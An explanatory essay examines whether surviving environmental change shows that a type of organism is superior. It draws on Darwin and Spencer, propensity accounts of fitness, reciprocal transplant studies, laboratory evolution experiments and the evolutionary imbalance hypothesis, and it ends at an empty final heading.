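# Does survival in changing environments show that the survivors are superior?

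## What does it mean to call survivors superior?

The grey squirrel is native to eastern North America. Landowners began releasing it in Britain in the 1870s, and it has since replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales. Because the grey outlasted the red there, many people who know this history conclude that it is the superior squirrel. People have reasoned the same way about mammals and dinosaurs, and some now do so about AI systems that might succeed humanity.

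Whether survival shows superiority depends on what "superior" means and on how one kind of organism replaces another. Much of the confusion concerns the phrase "survival of the fittest", which readers were misreading within a decade of its coinage.

### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858. The biologist Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes his 1970 and 1978 versions of them: individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more cubs.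 Their cubs tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over many generations.

These conditions are rough, since philosophers have described populations that evolve without meeting them, for instance where two variants leave equally many offspring but one breeds twice as fast, and others that meet them but do not evolve. They are still accurate enough to show what the process involves, and none of them refers to progress or quality. Lewontin even included the environment in his 1970 wording, writing that different types have different rates of survival and reproduction "in different environments".

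A small advantage can lead to almost complete replacement. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population carries some variant, that carriers pass it on faithfully, and that they leave 5 per cent more surviving offspring per generation than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, reaches 1 to 1 after about 94 generations, and reaches 99 to 1 after about 188. So even when one type has almost completely replaced another, we can't infer that its advantage was large.

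Biologists call that advantage a difference in fitness. Fitness is the expected survival and reproduction of a type of organism in a stated environment. The definition uses "expected" because actual results also depend on luck. Lightning, for example, can kill the fastest wolf. The environment is everything outside the organism that affects its fitness, including climate, rivals, predators, parasites and people. A red squirrel's environment includes grey squirrels and foresters who plant conifers. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection has spread because it helped the organisms that had it survive and reproduce in their environment at the time.

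Strictly speaking, natural selection acts on variants within a population, and the squirrels are two species. When one species displaces another, the process is ecological competition, perhaps combined with disease or human help. We can still call one species fitter than the other, but we still have to say in which environment.

### The history of "survival of the fittest"

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as another name for what Darwin had called natural selection. Darwin adopted it only after some persuasion. In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, Wallace complained that intelligent readers kept taking "natural selection" to imply somebody who selects. He cited two recent examples, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* and a book by the French philosopher Paul Janet, both of which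 faulted Darwin for leaving out an intelligent chooser. Wallace thought Spencer's term was "the plain expression of the facts". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, Wallace went through his own copy of the *Origin of Species*, crossing out "natural selection" and pencilling the new phrase in the margin.

Darwin, in his reply of 5 July 1866, agreed that "survival of the fittest" was an "excellent expression" but objected that it cannot govern a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a variation, but hardly that the survival of the fittest preserves it. He also thought "natural selection" too widely used to give up, and joked that its fate must now depend on the survival of the fittest. He eventually used both terms. The new phrase appeared in his 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants, and then in the fifth edition of the *Origin*,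 published in July or August 1869 according to Chancellor's *Darwin's Origin of species, fifth edition (1869)*. Darwin added it to the heading of the fourth chapter and at thirteen places in the text. In the third chapter, as Darwin Online's comparison with the earlier editions shows, he called it "more accurate" than his own term and "sometimes equally convenient".

Wallace wanted a term that didn't imply someone choosing, but "fittest" is a superlative and sounds like a grade. In everyday English, a fit person is strong and healthy, whereas Darwin meant "best suited". In the 1869 passage, he wrote that a variation tends to preserve the individuals that have it if it profits them in their "infinitely complex relations to other organic beings" and to their physical conditions of life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Darwin's Untimely Burial* (1976) that "improved", for Darwin,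 meant only better designed for the immediate, local environment. His example was the woolly mammoth, which evolved a shaggy coat after the climate got colder. The coat was a good design for the cold, but Gould saw nothing in it that was "progressive in any cosmic sense".

Darwin sometimes used less restrained language, as when he wrote of natural selection "favouring the good and rejecting the bad". On the closing page of the *Origin*, he said that the production of the higher animals follows from famine and death. So he did think selection had produced creatures worth admiring. But "fittest" in his theory does not mean "highest", and Gould notes that Darwin was fond of cases where selection had made animals simpler, such as parasites.

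In 1872 the philosopher James Martineau argued that evolution by competition presupposes a world arranged for progress, and he gave its law as the "survivorship of the better". Spencer defended "survival of the fittest" that June in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution*, replying that the wording was Martineau's alone. He argued that the organisms that survive are those fittest to thrive "under the conditions in which they are placed", and that they often survive because of what people would call inferiority. Other things equal, he reasoned, greater size, strength, activity and sagacity reduce fertility, so a species whose way of life does not require these traits gains by having less of them and more young. He thought this explained why so many parasites are simpler than their ancestors. He also claimed that parasite species outnumber all other animal species put together, but his argument does not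 need the count, because a single lineage that prospered by losing its faculties is enough to show that "fittest" does not mean "better".

Spencer was willing to rank animals, and in the same passage he calls the victims of parasites "immeasurably superior" to the parasites. But he kept that ranking separate from the one that survival produces, and in his example the two rankings are opposite.

### The inference, step by step

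Set out in full, the reasoning about the squirrels looks like this, with X for the survivor and Y for the type that disappeared:

1. X outlasted Y through changes in their environment.
2. X outlasted Y because X was better than Y.
3. Therefore X is objectively better than Y.

Step 1 is a historical claim, and it is often true. Step 2 adds a claim about cause, which the history alone does not establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that variants can reproduce at different rates without the difference between them being the cause. The cause may instead be drift, which is change due to chance in which organisms breed. A useful test is whether the same type would win again if the situation were repeated. Experimenters can repeat it with bacteria or fruit flies, but nobody can repeat a single extinction, so the evidence for step 2 has to come from knowledge of how the two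 organisms lived and what caused the extinction.

Some critics have held that step 2 is empty because, if "fittest" only means "those that survive", the fittest survive by definition. Chancellor takes this view of Spencer's phrase, and the journalist Tom Bethell based an attack on the whole of Darwinism on it in 1976. Gould replied to Bethell that an engineer who knew the climate was cooling could have said in advance that thick hair would help, so good design can be judged before we know what survives. The claim that the well designed survive is also not trivial, since serious naturalists once denied it. The palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt held that lineages grow old as individuals do, and that in an ageing lineage the best-designed members die while the deformed take over.

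Gould has the better argument, but it does not help the inference from survival to superiority. If Bethell were right, step 3, "X is better," would only restate step 1, that X survived, in more flattering terms. On Gould's account, step 2 is a substantive claim that X was better designed for certain conditions. Step 3 must therefore be limited to those conditions, but people usually leave them out when they make the argument.

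### Four things "better" can mean

The most modest reading is that X is fitter here and now, meaning that it can be expected to leave more surviving offspring in its present environment. To establish this for the squirrels, a biologist would mark animals of both species in the same wood and count survivors and young over several seasons. The finding would be solid, but it would cover only that wood and those seasons.

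Competitive superiority means doing better than a rival under the same stated conditions. Grey squirrels might be fitter than red squirrels in a particular wood because people feed them at bird tables that reds do not visit, but this would not show that greys would win on equal terms. Testing for superiority requires comparisons that hold food, crowding and exposure to disease equal. Researchers can compare each species kept alone with the two kept together, or remove greys from some woods but not others and see where reds recover.

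"Superior" can also mean generally robust, or able to do well across a wide range of environments. One victory proves little about robustness, however complete it is, and neither does a long run of victories under similar conditions. The evidence would be a record across many different environments, including harsh ones and ones the survivor has never met. Researchers should choose those environments before they know how the organism does in them, because a list of places where it flourished will always make it look robust. The words "through changes" in step 1 support this reading better than the other biological ones, and it gives people who believe survivors are superior a real basis for their argument.

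Moral worth is the value that gives us reason to want something to exist or continue, whatever its ability to survive. People who argue about it consider, for example, whether a creature can suffer or enjoy its life, and what would be lost if it were gone. We can't infer moral worth from a count of surviving squirrels without a premise that links survival to value, and that premise needs its own defence. Political writers have often left the premise out, with harmful results.

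It is easy to slip from one of these meanings to another without noticing. This happens within a few lines of an older essay on natural selection, reproduced on the site Evolving Thoughts. The essay begins with the claim that creatures "most in harmony with surrounding circumstances" have a daily advantage over those less in harmony. That is fitness in the current environment, a claim Darwin could have accepted. But after a "Thus", the winners are described as "the most perfect specimens" of each race and tribe. They are the strongest, swiftest and healthiest, which suggests robustness in any setting, and they "overcome their competitors", which is competitive superiority. They are also "the most courageous". Courage is a virtue, and a reader who admires the survivors for it is close to thinking that they deserved to live. The opening claim supports none of these additions, since a slow,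 timid animal that hides well may be in excellent harmony with its surroundings.

### What "objectively" adds

An objective ranking, as in step 3, has to hold no matter who does the judging. When people call survivors objectively superior, they also mean that the ranking holds in every environment.

Fitness meets the first demand, because which squirrel leaves more young in a given wood does not depend on the observer's tastes. This makes the inference more persuasive than it should be, since its defenders can rightly say that nobody's opinion decided the outcome. But fitness is still relative to an environment, much as a key's fit is relative to a lock, and nobody asks which key fits best in general. Moral worth presents nearly the reverse difficulty. It is not supposed to vary with a creature's environment, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether judgements of worth can be true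 independently of those who make them.

Let w(X, E) be the fitness of type X in environment E. X is fitter than Y here and now if w(X, E) is greater than w(Y, E) in the current environment. X is fitter whatever the environment if the inequality holds for every E, so a single environment in which Y does better is enough to refute that claim. A defender may reasonably restrict the claim to environments that could realistically occur, but it then becomes a claim about general robustness over some range of environments, and that range has to be stated and tested.

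## Can one organism be fitter than another regardless of environment?

If "the fittest" meant only "those that survived", nobody could ask whether grey squirrels would be fitter than red squirrels in a forest where neither has lived, because there would be no survivors to compare. Gould's engineer answers the charge of emptiness for one animal and one trait. Philosophers of biology wanted a definition of fitness they could use to answer it in general.

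*A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Pence and Ramsey, 2013) notes that the tautology problem arises if we define fitness by actual outcomes, because fitness then can't explain those outcomes. The problem matters because Darwin's theory explains why organisms look designed without supposing a designer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness points out that the success of this explanation depends on what "fitness" means.

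### Fitness as a disposition

Robert Brandon, in *Adaptation and Evolutionary Theory* (1978), and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), replied that fitness is a disposition, or propensity. Solubility, for example, is a disposition: salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, an organism's fitness is its capacity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment, whether or not it gets the chance. Mills and Beatty considered identical twins, one of which is killed by lightning while the other lives and reproduces. The twins had the same abilities and lived in the same place, so it would be odd to call the survivor fitter.

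In a hypothetical lowland meadow, 40 per cent of the seeds of plant type A grow up, and each grown plant leaves 30 offspring. Of type B's seeds, 50 per cent grow up, and each grown plant leaves 16. A seed of type A therefore leaves 12 offspring on average (0.4 × 30) and a seed of type B leaves 8 (0.5 × 16), so A is fitter in the meadow. But if a gardener plants one seed of each there, B will leave more offspring whenever its seed grows up and A's does not, which happens 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6). With a hundred seeds of each type, B leaves more offspring only about one time in a hundred.

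The claim that the fitter type usually leaves more offspring could therefore be false in any given case, and it becomes more reliable as numbers grow. The definition also lets biologists separate selection from drift. If fitness were the final count, B would have been the fitter type every time it won, and no win could be attributed to luck.

One objection to this account comes from Henry Byerly, who wrote in *Fitness as a Function* that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense" and at best points towards an explanation. This is fair against anyone who offers "fitness" as the whole explanation. A chemist explains dissolving by describing how water pulls the charged particles of salt apart, and a botanist would have to explain A's success by describing, say, its deep roots. But the objection also shows why the environment belongs in the definition. Deep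 roots help only where there is water deep in the soil, so the botanist would have to describe the meadow too.

Another difficulty is deciding over what period to count descendants. In 1989 Beatty and Mills, who by then published as Susan Finsen, criticized their own earlier account and asked why fitness should cover a single generation. A plant that leaves twelve sterile seedlings has more offspring than one that leaves eight fertile seedlings, but it will have no grandchildren. Pence and Ramsey responded with a revised account based on the possible futures of an organism's whole line of descendants. Lengthening the period matters most when conditions vary between generations, as they do over the history of a long-lived lineage.

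In *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*, Elliott Sober raises the objection that bears most directly on claims of superiority. Biologists usually calculate a trait's fitness by averaging the fitness of the individuals that have it. Suppose that all the long-legged wolves in a population, and no others, have dark coats. Dark coats and long legs then have the same fitness, even if the dark coat does nothing or is a slight handicap. A trait can therefore have high fitness without contributing to survival. Someone who admires a surviving type for its intelligence or aggression still has to show that this trait helped it survive.

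These objections concern which number best measures the disposition and what that number explains, so they do not revive the charge of emptiness. Settling them also would not remove the environment from the definition, because a capacity to survive is always a capacity to survive in some environment.

### A ranking that reverses

Now suppose the gardener also plants A and B on a mountain, where a seed of type A leaves 3 offspring on average and a seed of type B leaves 6. In the notation w(type, environment), w(A, lowland) = 12 and w(B, lowland) = 8, but w(A, highland) = 3 and w(B, highland) = 6. This is a rank reversal, meaning that the type that is fitter in one environment is less fit in the other. Someone who had seen only the meadow would have said that A was the better plant, which is true in the meadow but not on the mountain.

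Averaging the scores across the two sites does not settle which plant is fitter, because the result depends on how much weight each site gets. With equal weights, A scores 7.5 and B scores 7. If a share p of the seeds falls on the mountain, A's average is 12 − 9p and B's is 8 − 2p, so B has the higher average when p is more than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The value of p depends on the landscape rather than the plants, and a landslide or a warmer century would change it.

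A third type, C, makes a better case for superiority.

| Type | Offspring per seed, lowland | Offspring per seed, highland |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 13 | 7 |

C leaves more offspring than either rival at both sites, so it ranks first however the two sites are weighted. Its advantage isn't specific to the lowland or the highland, which makes it the best choice of the three plants for this landscape.

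The table still ranks C only across the two environments tested. C might owe its advantage to thin leaves that grow quickly, and those leaves might lose it the lead at a third site with salt spray or a certain beetle. The experiment does not show whether such a site exists. Testing more sites would strengthen the case for C, especially if they differed from the first two in ways that matter to plants, but ten more lowland meadows would add little.

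A few fitness rankings hold in every environment. A mutation that stops every embryo from developing gives its carriers a fitness of zero everywhere, so carriers of a working version of the gene are at least as fit in all environments and fitter wherever the organism can live at all. Milder damage to basic machinery may lower fitness in almost every environment. So "fitter regardless of environment" isn't a contradiction. But the clearest examples compare a working organism with a broken one, while the disputes people care about usually concern two working organisms.

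### Moving organisms between environments

To test whether real populations behave like A and B, biologists can do a reciprocal transplant, in which they raise each population in its own habitat and in the other's. *Plasticity leaves a phenotypic signature during local adaptation*, a review of such experiments on plants, describes the basic design as four groups: population A in environment A, A in B, B in B, and B in A.

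The experimenter first collects seeds from the two places. Ideally, she then raises a generation under common conditions, since a seed whose mother grew on poor soil may be small and weak for reasons other than its genes. She plants both populations at both sites, mixing them so that neither gets the better ground, and records how many plants survive and how many seeds or fruits they produce. Multiplying survival by reproduction gives an estimate of fitness. Counting only the survivors can mislead. In the invented lowland meadow, more of B's seeds grew up, but A was fitter because its survivors reproduced more.

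The four numbers can be compared in two ways, known as "local against foreign" and "home against away". The first compares the two populations at the same site. The native does better than the newcomer at both sites, with A ahead in the lowland (12 offspring against 8) and B ahead in the highland (6 against 3). The second compares each population with itself at the two sites. A does better at home, leaving 12 offspring there and 3 away, but B does worse at home, leaving 6 there and 8 away.

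B fails because the meadow is richer, and almost any plant would do better there. B still beats A two to one on the mountain, so its failure doesn't show that it is badly suited to living there. The "local against foreign" test is therefore the right one for deciding which of two types is fitter. A full rank reversal requires each population to outperform the other in its own habitat.

Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey ran the most famous transplant experiments in California, with gardens at Stanford, near sea level, and at Mather and Timberline, about 1,400 and 3,050 metres up in the Sierra Nevada. They published their *Experimental Studies on the Nature of Species* from 1940. One of their plants, the sticky cinquefoil, is related to the strawberry and grows from the coast to the high mountains. They divided single plants into pieces and grew the pieces in all three gardens, so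 that genetically identical plants faced three climates. Coastal plants grew well at Stanford but rarely survived at Timberline. Alpine plants coped with the short mountain summer but did poorly near the coast, where they stayed small and went dormant in winters mild enough for the coastal plants to keep growing.

Because the pieces were genetically identical, differences between the stations had to come from the environment, and differences between coastal and alpine plants in the same garden had to come mostly from their genes. The work is limited as evidence about fitness because the three botanists recorded growth, flowering and survival more thoroughly than lifetime numbers of offspring. They had also chosen very different climates, so a reader might conclude from these gardens alone that every population is best at home.

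### How often natives win

Two surveys of the literature corrected that impression. *A Meta-Analysis of Local Adaptation in Plants* (Leimu and Fischer, 2008) covered 35 published studies of 32 plant species, with 1,032 comparisons of local and foreign plants. *A Quantitative Survey of Local Adaptation and Fitness Trade-Offs* (Hereford, 2009) covered 74 studies: 50 of plants, 21 of animals, two of fungi and one of single-celled protists. Hereford was stricter about what counted as fitness, including only field experiments that had measured survival or reproduction and leaving out those that relied on growth.

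In both surveys, local organisms did at least as well as foreign ones in about 71 per cent of comparisons. In Hereford's survey, the share falls to 65 per cent if ties do not count as wins for the local organism. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, so local organisms have a real advantage, but they often lose.

Hereford put flies, fungi and grasses on one scale by dividing the difference in fitness between native and foreigner by the mean fitness of all populations at the site. For the invented plants, the native's advantage would be (12 − 8)/10 = 0.40 in the lowland and (6 − 3)/4.5 = 0.67 in the highland. The average over his 777 estimates was 0.45. He reports this as natives having 45 per cent greater fitness, but the figure is a percentage of the site's mean fitness. At a site with only two populations, it would mean that the native left about 58 per cent more offspring than the foreigner.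 This is a large effect, since a rare variant with an advantage of 5 per cent can replace nearly all the others.

A native can win at one site without any reversal, however, because it may be a type like C that wins everywhere. Both surveys therefore compared pairs of populations across pairs of sites. Leimu and Fischer found that each population did better at home in 45.3 per cent of pairs, one population won at both sites in 51.4 per cent, and each did worse at home in 3.3 per cent. These percentages correspond to 96, 109 and 7 of the 212 pairs in their statistical tests, although their abstract gives the first as a share of all 1,032 comparisons. Hereford found full reversals in 48 per cent of pairs and one population winning at both sites in 43 per cent.

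In roughly half the pairs, one population did better at both its own site and its rival's, which is evidence against the assumption that a winner in one place must lose in another. Types like C are common, at least when the test covers two sites.

These results count even more strongly against the opposite assumption, that some populations are simply better than others. If that were true, the winner at one site would nearly always win at the other too. It did so only about half the time, as often as we would expect by chance. Hereford compared each population's advantage at home with its advantage over the same rival at the rival's site and found a correlation of −0.14, so success at home predicted almost nothing about success away, and the slight relationship was negative. However, chance would also have made both populations lose at home in a quarter of the pairs, far more often than Leimu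 and Fischer found. When the ranking changed between sites, it nearly always changed in favour of the locals, as we would expect from natural selection.

Some of the apparent winners at both sites, and some of the apparent reversals, must be noise. Only 43 of Hereford's studies reported whether the differences between particular pairs were statistically significant. In those studies, 54 per cent of the native advantages were significant, compared with 21 per cent of the foreign ones. Hereford also thought his figures were probably too high, because researchers tend to run these experiments where they already expect local adaptation, such as along steep mountainsides or across continents. Leimu and Fischer checked for this bias among plants and found no difference between studies that picked sites at random and those that picked them for their contrasts, but with 36 data sets they could have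 missed a modest bias.

Leimu and Fischer also found a large effect of population size. Each population did better than the other at its own site in 52.3 per cent of pairs of large populations (those with more than a thousand flowering plants), but in only 9.3 per cent of pairs of small ones. They suggest that small populations lack the genetic variety that selection needs, suffer from inbreeding, and lose useful variants by chance. Hereford also thought that genetic drift often keeps populations from adapting to their surroundings. A population may therefore do poorly almost everywhere, including at home. A newcomer that displaces it may be fitter across a wide range of environments because its rival is damaged, just as the working gene is fitter than the lethal mutation.

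The surveys mostly compared populations of a single species, so their percentages can't be applied directly to comparisons between two species, such as the red and the grey squirrel. Two species differ in many more ways, which allows for both more reversals and larger general advantages.

### Environments that change in place

An organism's environment can also change while the organism stays in place. Hereford kept different years of the same experiment separate because some populations were locally adapted in one year and did worse than foreign populations at the same site in the next. Averaging the years would have hidden this reversal.

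Climate change does this on a larger scale. *Catch me if you can*, a study of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant, combines results from 42 gardens around the world. It plots each plant's fitness against the difference in temperature between the garden and the plant's place of origin. If the plants suit their present homes, fitness should peak where the difference is zero. If the climate has warmed faster than the plants have evolved, the peak shifts, and plants do best somewhere cooler than where they now live. Biologists call this adaptation lag, and the study concludes that thale cress shows it.

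Field transplants of many species show the same problem as the weed. Populations perform worse when temperatures differ from those they evolved under, and a difference of only 2 degrees Celsius can erode the advantage that natives get from being suited to their home's soil, neighbours and other features. Natives can therefore lose their home advantage even though nothing about them has got worse.

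Adaptation lag also makes real cases that look like type C harder to interpret. *Phenotypic plasticity is broadly adaptive across an elevation gradient* reports that cutleaf monkeyflowers, an annual wildflower, had higher total fitness if they came from low elevation than if they came from high elevation, in both low and high gardens. The researchers had expected each type to do better in its own zone, and they describe the low-elevation type as more robust across habitats. The gardens were not at the exact sites the plants came from, so the experiment tested adaptation to elevation, not strictly to the home site. The researchers also name adaptation lag as one possible cause. If that is right, the high-elevation plants may have been fitter at high elevation some decades ago, and the low-elevation plants' advantage in both gardens depends on when the experiment was done.

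*Variation among populations of Quercus macrocarpa in a reciprocal transplant experiment* describes bur oaks planted in gardens along a line from south to north. In the Oklahoma garden, which had the hottest climate, trees from Oklahoma survived better, grew more and had higher fitness than the others. The researchers expect that with 2 degrees of warming this population might be able to spread northwards. If it does, and northern oaks decline, the more accurate explanation would be that Oklahoma's climate had moved north, though an observer in the next century could easily conclude that the southern oak had been the better tree all along.

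In some experiments, origin makes little difference. *No evidence for local adaptation and an epigenetic underpinning*, a study of plants of disturbed ground in Germany, found that local and non-local plants performed about equally on average across all the species. But local thorn apples were more likely to flower than non-local ones in both regions tested, while non-local fat hen produced more reproductive tissue than local fat hen in both. Weeds of roadsides and rubbish heaps may have less to gain from a close fit to one region, because disturbed ground is similar in many places. This explanation is a guess, but we should expect a lack of local adaptation wherever two sites present organisms with much the same problems.

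Researchers can't always tell in advance which differences between sites will matter. In Hereford's survey, natives had larger advantages where the two home sites differed more in the features researchers had measured, such as elevation or the frequency of predators. But those differences explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in the size of the advantage, which may be partly because researchers tend to measure the weather. In *New paper*, a post about a later meta-analysis he worked on, Yoder (2020) writes that selection by physical conditions such as high elevation may often be weaker than selection by other species. Two valleys with the same temperature and rainfall can be very different environments for a plant if only one contains a certain fungus.

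### What improvement costs

The field surveys show that reversals are common, but not why. A natural explanation is a trade-off, where whatever makes an organism better in one place makes it worse in another. Thick fur, for example, keeps an animal warm in winter but overheats it in summer. If every improvement came with a matching loss, no type could be generally better than another.

Laboratory evolution can test this, because experimenters control the environment and can keep the ancestors for comparison. The best-known example is an experiment that the American biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain and fed them a small amount of glucose, a simple sugar. Each day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, which allows between six and seven generations. The laboratory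 also freezes samples at intervals. Bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can revive an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. This is about as clean a test of competitive superiority as biology offers, since both face the same food, temperature and crowding.

After tens of thousands of generations on glucose, the descendants grow far faster in those flasks than their ancestor does. But they also lost abilities they didn't need there. All twelve populations lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose, within the first 2,000 generations. Researchers traced this loss to deletions of the genes for using ribose, and found that the deletions gave the bacteria a small advantage on glucose. This is a trade-off in the strict sense because the same change helped the bacteria on glucose and harmed them on ribose.

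For some years, most of the losses seemed to be of this kind. Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx re-examined the question in 2014, in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution of Substrate Specificity in Escherichia coli*. Earlier work had mostly used an indirect test of whether cells were respiring on a given food, but Leiby and Marx measured how fast bacteria from generation 50,000 grew on a range of foods. They found far fewer losses than the earlier work had suggested, and many gains on foods that the bacteria had not met during the experiment. The losses occurred mainly in populations that had evolved a high mutation rate. The most likely cause was a buildup of mutations that damaged the machinery for using other foods, because selection does not remove such mutations when glucose is the only food.

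The reason an organism lost the ability to use ribose makes no difference when it suddenly finds itself on ribose, but it matters a great deal to whether one organism can be fitter than another regardless of environment. If the cause were trade-offs, improvement would unavoidably bring specialisation. Decay through disuse is avoidable, at least in principle, because a population that regularly needs an ability will keep it. The gains Leiby and Marx found also show that selection in one narrow environment can improve an organism in others it has never encountered. Someone who believes in general superiority can fairly cite this as evidence.

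Trade-offs also vary in other laboratory work. *Data from: The emergence of performance trade-offs during local adaptation* (2016), which accompanies a review of evolution experiments, notes that the gene variants behind local adaptation often don't reduce fitness in other environments, although theorists had expected them to. Hereford cites an experiment by Albert Bennett and Lenski in which *E. coli* adapted to new temperatures, and about a third of the cases showed no trade-off. In another experiment he cites, bacteria that adapted to the lowest pH (the most acid conditions) always lost fitness elsewhere, while those that adapted to a pH closer to their ancestors' did so in only one case out of five. In his own survey, Hereford likewise found stronger trade-offs where the two home environments differed more. If a type does well across similar environments, we therefore have little reason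 to expect it to do well in a very different one.

So rank reversals are common but far from universal. A critic of superiority who says that "fitness is relative" still has to name a realistic environment in which the loser would have won, and give evidence for it. A defender can't infer general superiority from a win in one environment, because that inference would have failed about half the time in the field surveys. Both need measurements of the particular organisms in particular places.

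### When each winner beats the last

One might argue from history that if each new type in a lineage arose by beating the one before it, always in the same environment, the latest type must be better than all its predecessors, just as a runner who breaks a record is faster than every earlier record holder.

This argument assumes that fitness is transitive, meaning that if Z beats Y and Y beats X, then Z beats X. Running times are transitive because each runner has a single number that does not depend on who else is in the race, but fitness is not always transitive. Sean Buskirk and colleagues showed this with baker's yeast in *Adaptive Evolution of Nontransitive Fitness in Yeast* (2020). They took an early, an intermediate and a late yeast from one line of descent in a 1,000-generation experiment. The intermediate yeast beat the early one and the late yeast beat the intermediate one, but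 the late yeast lost to the early one.

A virus inside the yeast cells explained the result. In the early yeast, the virus made the cells release a toxin and also protected them against it. The virus deteriorated as the line evolved, because selection was also acting on the viruses within each cell, where defective copies could outcompete working ones. The intermediate yeast no longer made the toxin but was still immune to it, so it could live beside its ancestor and beat it with the help of useful mutations in its own genes. The late yeast had lost the immunity as well. This made no difference against the intermediate yeast, which released no toxin, but the ancestor's toxin killed it. Nearly half of the roughly 140 populations in the experiment had evolved through changes in both the yeast's genes and the virus, but they did not necessarily all lose to their ancestors.

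Rivals are part of the environment, which resolves the apparent paradox. The sugar, temperature and flasks were the same throughout, but the late yeast faced one environment when its neighbours were harmless and another when they were poisonous. No single score for each yeast could reproduce the three results, because the late yeast would have to score higher than the intermediate, the intermediate higher than the early, and the early higher than the late. Each new type in a lineage can outcompete the one it replaces, and the latest can still be unable to beat a type that disappeared long ago.

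## Do invading species show that some survivors are better competitors?

In the *Origin of Species*, Darwin argued that recent forms must be higher than ancient ones because each new species arose by having some advantage over the forms before it. The yeast experiment undermines this argument. But Darwin also described a direct contest between ancient and living species, which would not depend on a series of separate victories. If the animals and plants of the Eocene, an epoch that ended about 34 million years ago, were released among living species in a similar climate, he thought they "would certainly be beaten and exterminated". He thought the Eocene species would, in turn, have exterminated the species of the age before.

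Nobody can hold that contest, and Darwin admitted that he could see "no way of testing this sort of progress". Comparing bodies would not help, because crustaceans that were not the highest of their class might have beaten the highest molluscs. Darwin Online's side-by-side comparison of the book's editions shows that he had also removed the word "certainly" by 1866.

### Darwin's New Zealand test

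Darwin instead compared species from different regions. European species had spread so fast over New Zealand, and had taken so many places that natives must have held, that he expected British animals and plants to exterminate many of the natives if all of them were released there. Hardly any species from the southern hemisphere had gone wild in Europe, so he doubted that many New Zealand species would take places from British ones if all of them were released in Great Britain. He concluded that "under this point of view" British species "may be said to be higher" than those of New Zealand.

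This comparison is a reciprocal transplant of two countries' wildlife. If Darwin was right about both directions, British species as a group resemble the hypothetical plant C, which won at both sites. His comparison is therefore the right kind of evidence for a claim of superiority.

Darwin's wording became bolder from 1869, when, as Darwin Online records, he wrote that British forms "stand much higher in the scale". But he kept the phrase "Under this point of view" and the next sentence, which says that the most skilful naturalist could not have foreseen the result by examining the species of the two countries. If an expert can't identify the higher species by examining them, "higher" means little more here than "likely to win". Elsewhere in the book, Darwin wrote that New Zealand's native species are "perfect one compared with another", even though they were giving way to arrivals from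 Europe. Their ancestors had competed only among themselves, so selection had improved them only by that standard.

Darwin's evidence is weaker than the thought experiment, in which every species of each country gets a chance in the other. His evidence came from colonisation. Settlers had carried British crops, livestock and weeds to New Zealand for decades, and had cleared forest to make pasture much like that at home. Far fewer New Zealand species made the journey back, and a few of those have since done well in Britain, including a mud snail and a flatworm that eats earthworms. *Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species* lists several explanations ecologists have proposed for why some places have more introduced plants than others. Islands may be easier to invade, the southern hemisphere may be more invaded than the northern, and lands of mass European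 settlement may have received more species. New Zealand fits all three, so Darwin's observations alone can't show that its natives were weaker competitors.

### Why some regions might produce better competitors

In 2014 the ecologists Jason Fridley and Dov Sax developed Darwin's remarks into what they call the evolutionary imbalance hypothesis. They assume that evolution is imperfect, because selection can only work with the variants a lineage's history happens to supply. They also assume that good adaptations have had more opportunities to arise in some regions than in others. Finally, similar conditions recur around the world, so lineages on different continents have adapted separately to the same challenges, such as growing in the shade of a temperate forest. When people bring those lineages together, the ones from regions with more opportunities for good adaptations should tend to outcompete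 the others.

A region can be more favourable because its populations are large. In a standard model, a new mutation that raises fitness by 5 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of spreading, since most new mutations disappear by luck while still rare. A region with ten times as many plants produces ten times as many such mutations. Darwin made a similar point in a passage quoted in Brown University's account of the hypothesis, writing that competition had advanced such species to "a higher stage of perfection or dominating power".

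Diversity helps too, because more lineages mean stiffer competition and more independent chances to evolve a good solution to each problem. If each lineage's way of coping with shade were given a random score from 0 to 100, the best of four lineages would score 80 on average, and the best of nineteen would score 95. When the two floras meet, the best of all 23 lineages will usually come from the richer one, but about one time in six it will come from the poorer one. So even if the hypothesis is right, it describes a tendency and can't identify the better species in a given pair. Fridley and Sax say that the hypothesis alone does not predict the success of individual species.

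The third feature is stability, which gives lineages longer to adapt to the same conditions. Zimmer (2014), in *On Superiority*, uses his home in Connecticut as an example. A mile of ice covered the site 20,000 years ago, and plants returned from the south only about 13,000 years ago. Parts of East Asia have a similar climate but had no such interruption. On this account, the Japanese barberry now spreading through Connecticut's woods comes from a place where plants had longer to adapt to such woods.

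The hypothesis can also be true only if general improvement is possible. The ecologist David Tilman argued in 2011 that competing species everywhere face the same trade-offs, so floras that evolved apart should still be about equally matched. For example, a plant on any continent can't put the same sugar into both roots and leaves. But laboratory bacteria have sometimes improved in one environment without getting worse in others, so we need to measure whether every flora has reached the same limit rather than assume it.

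### Testing the hypothesis

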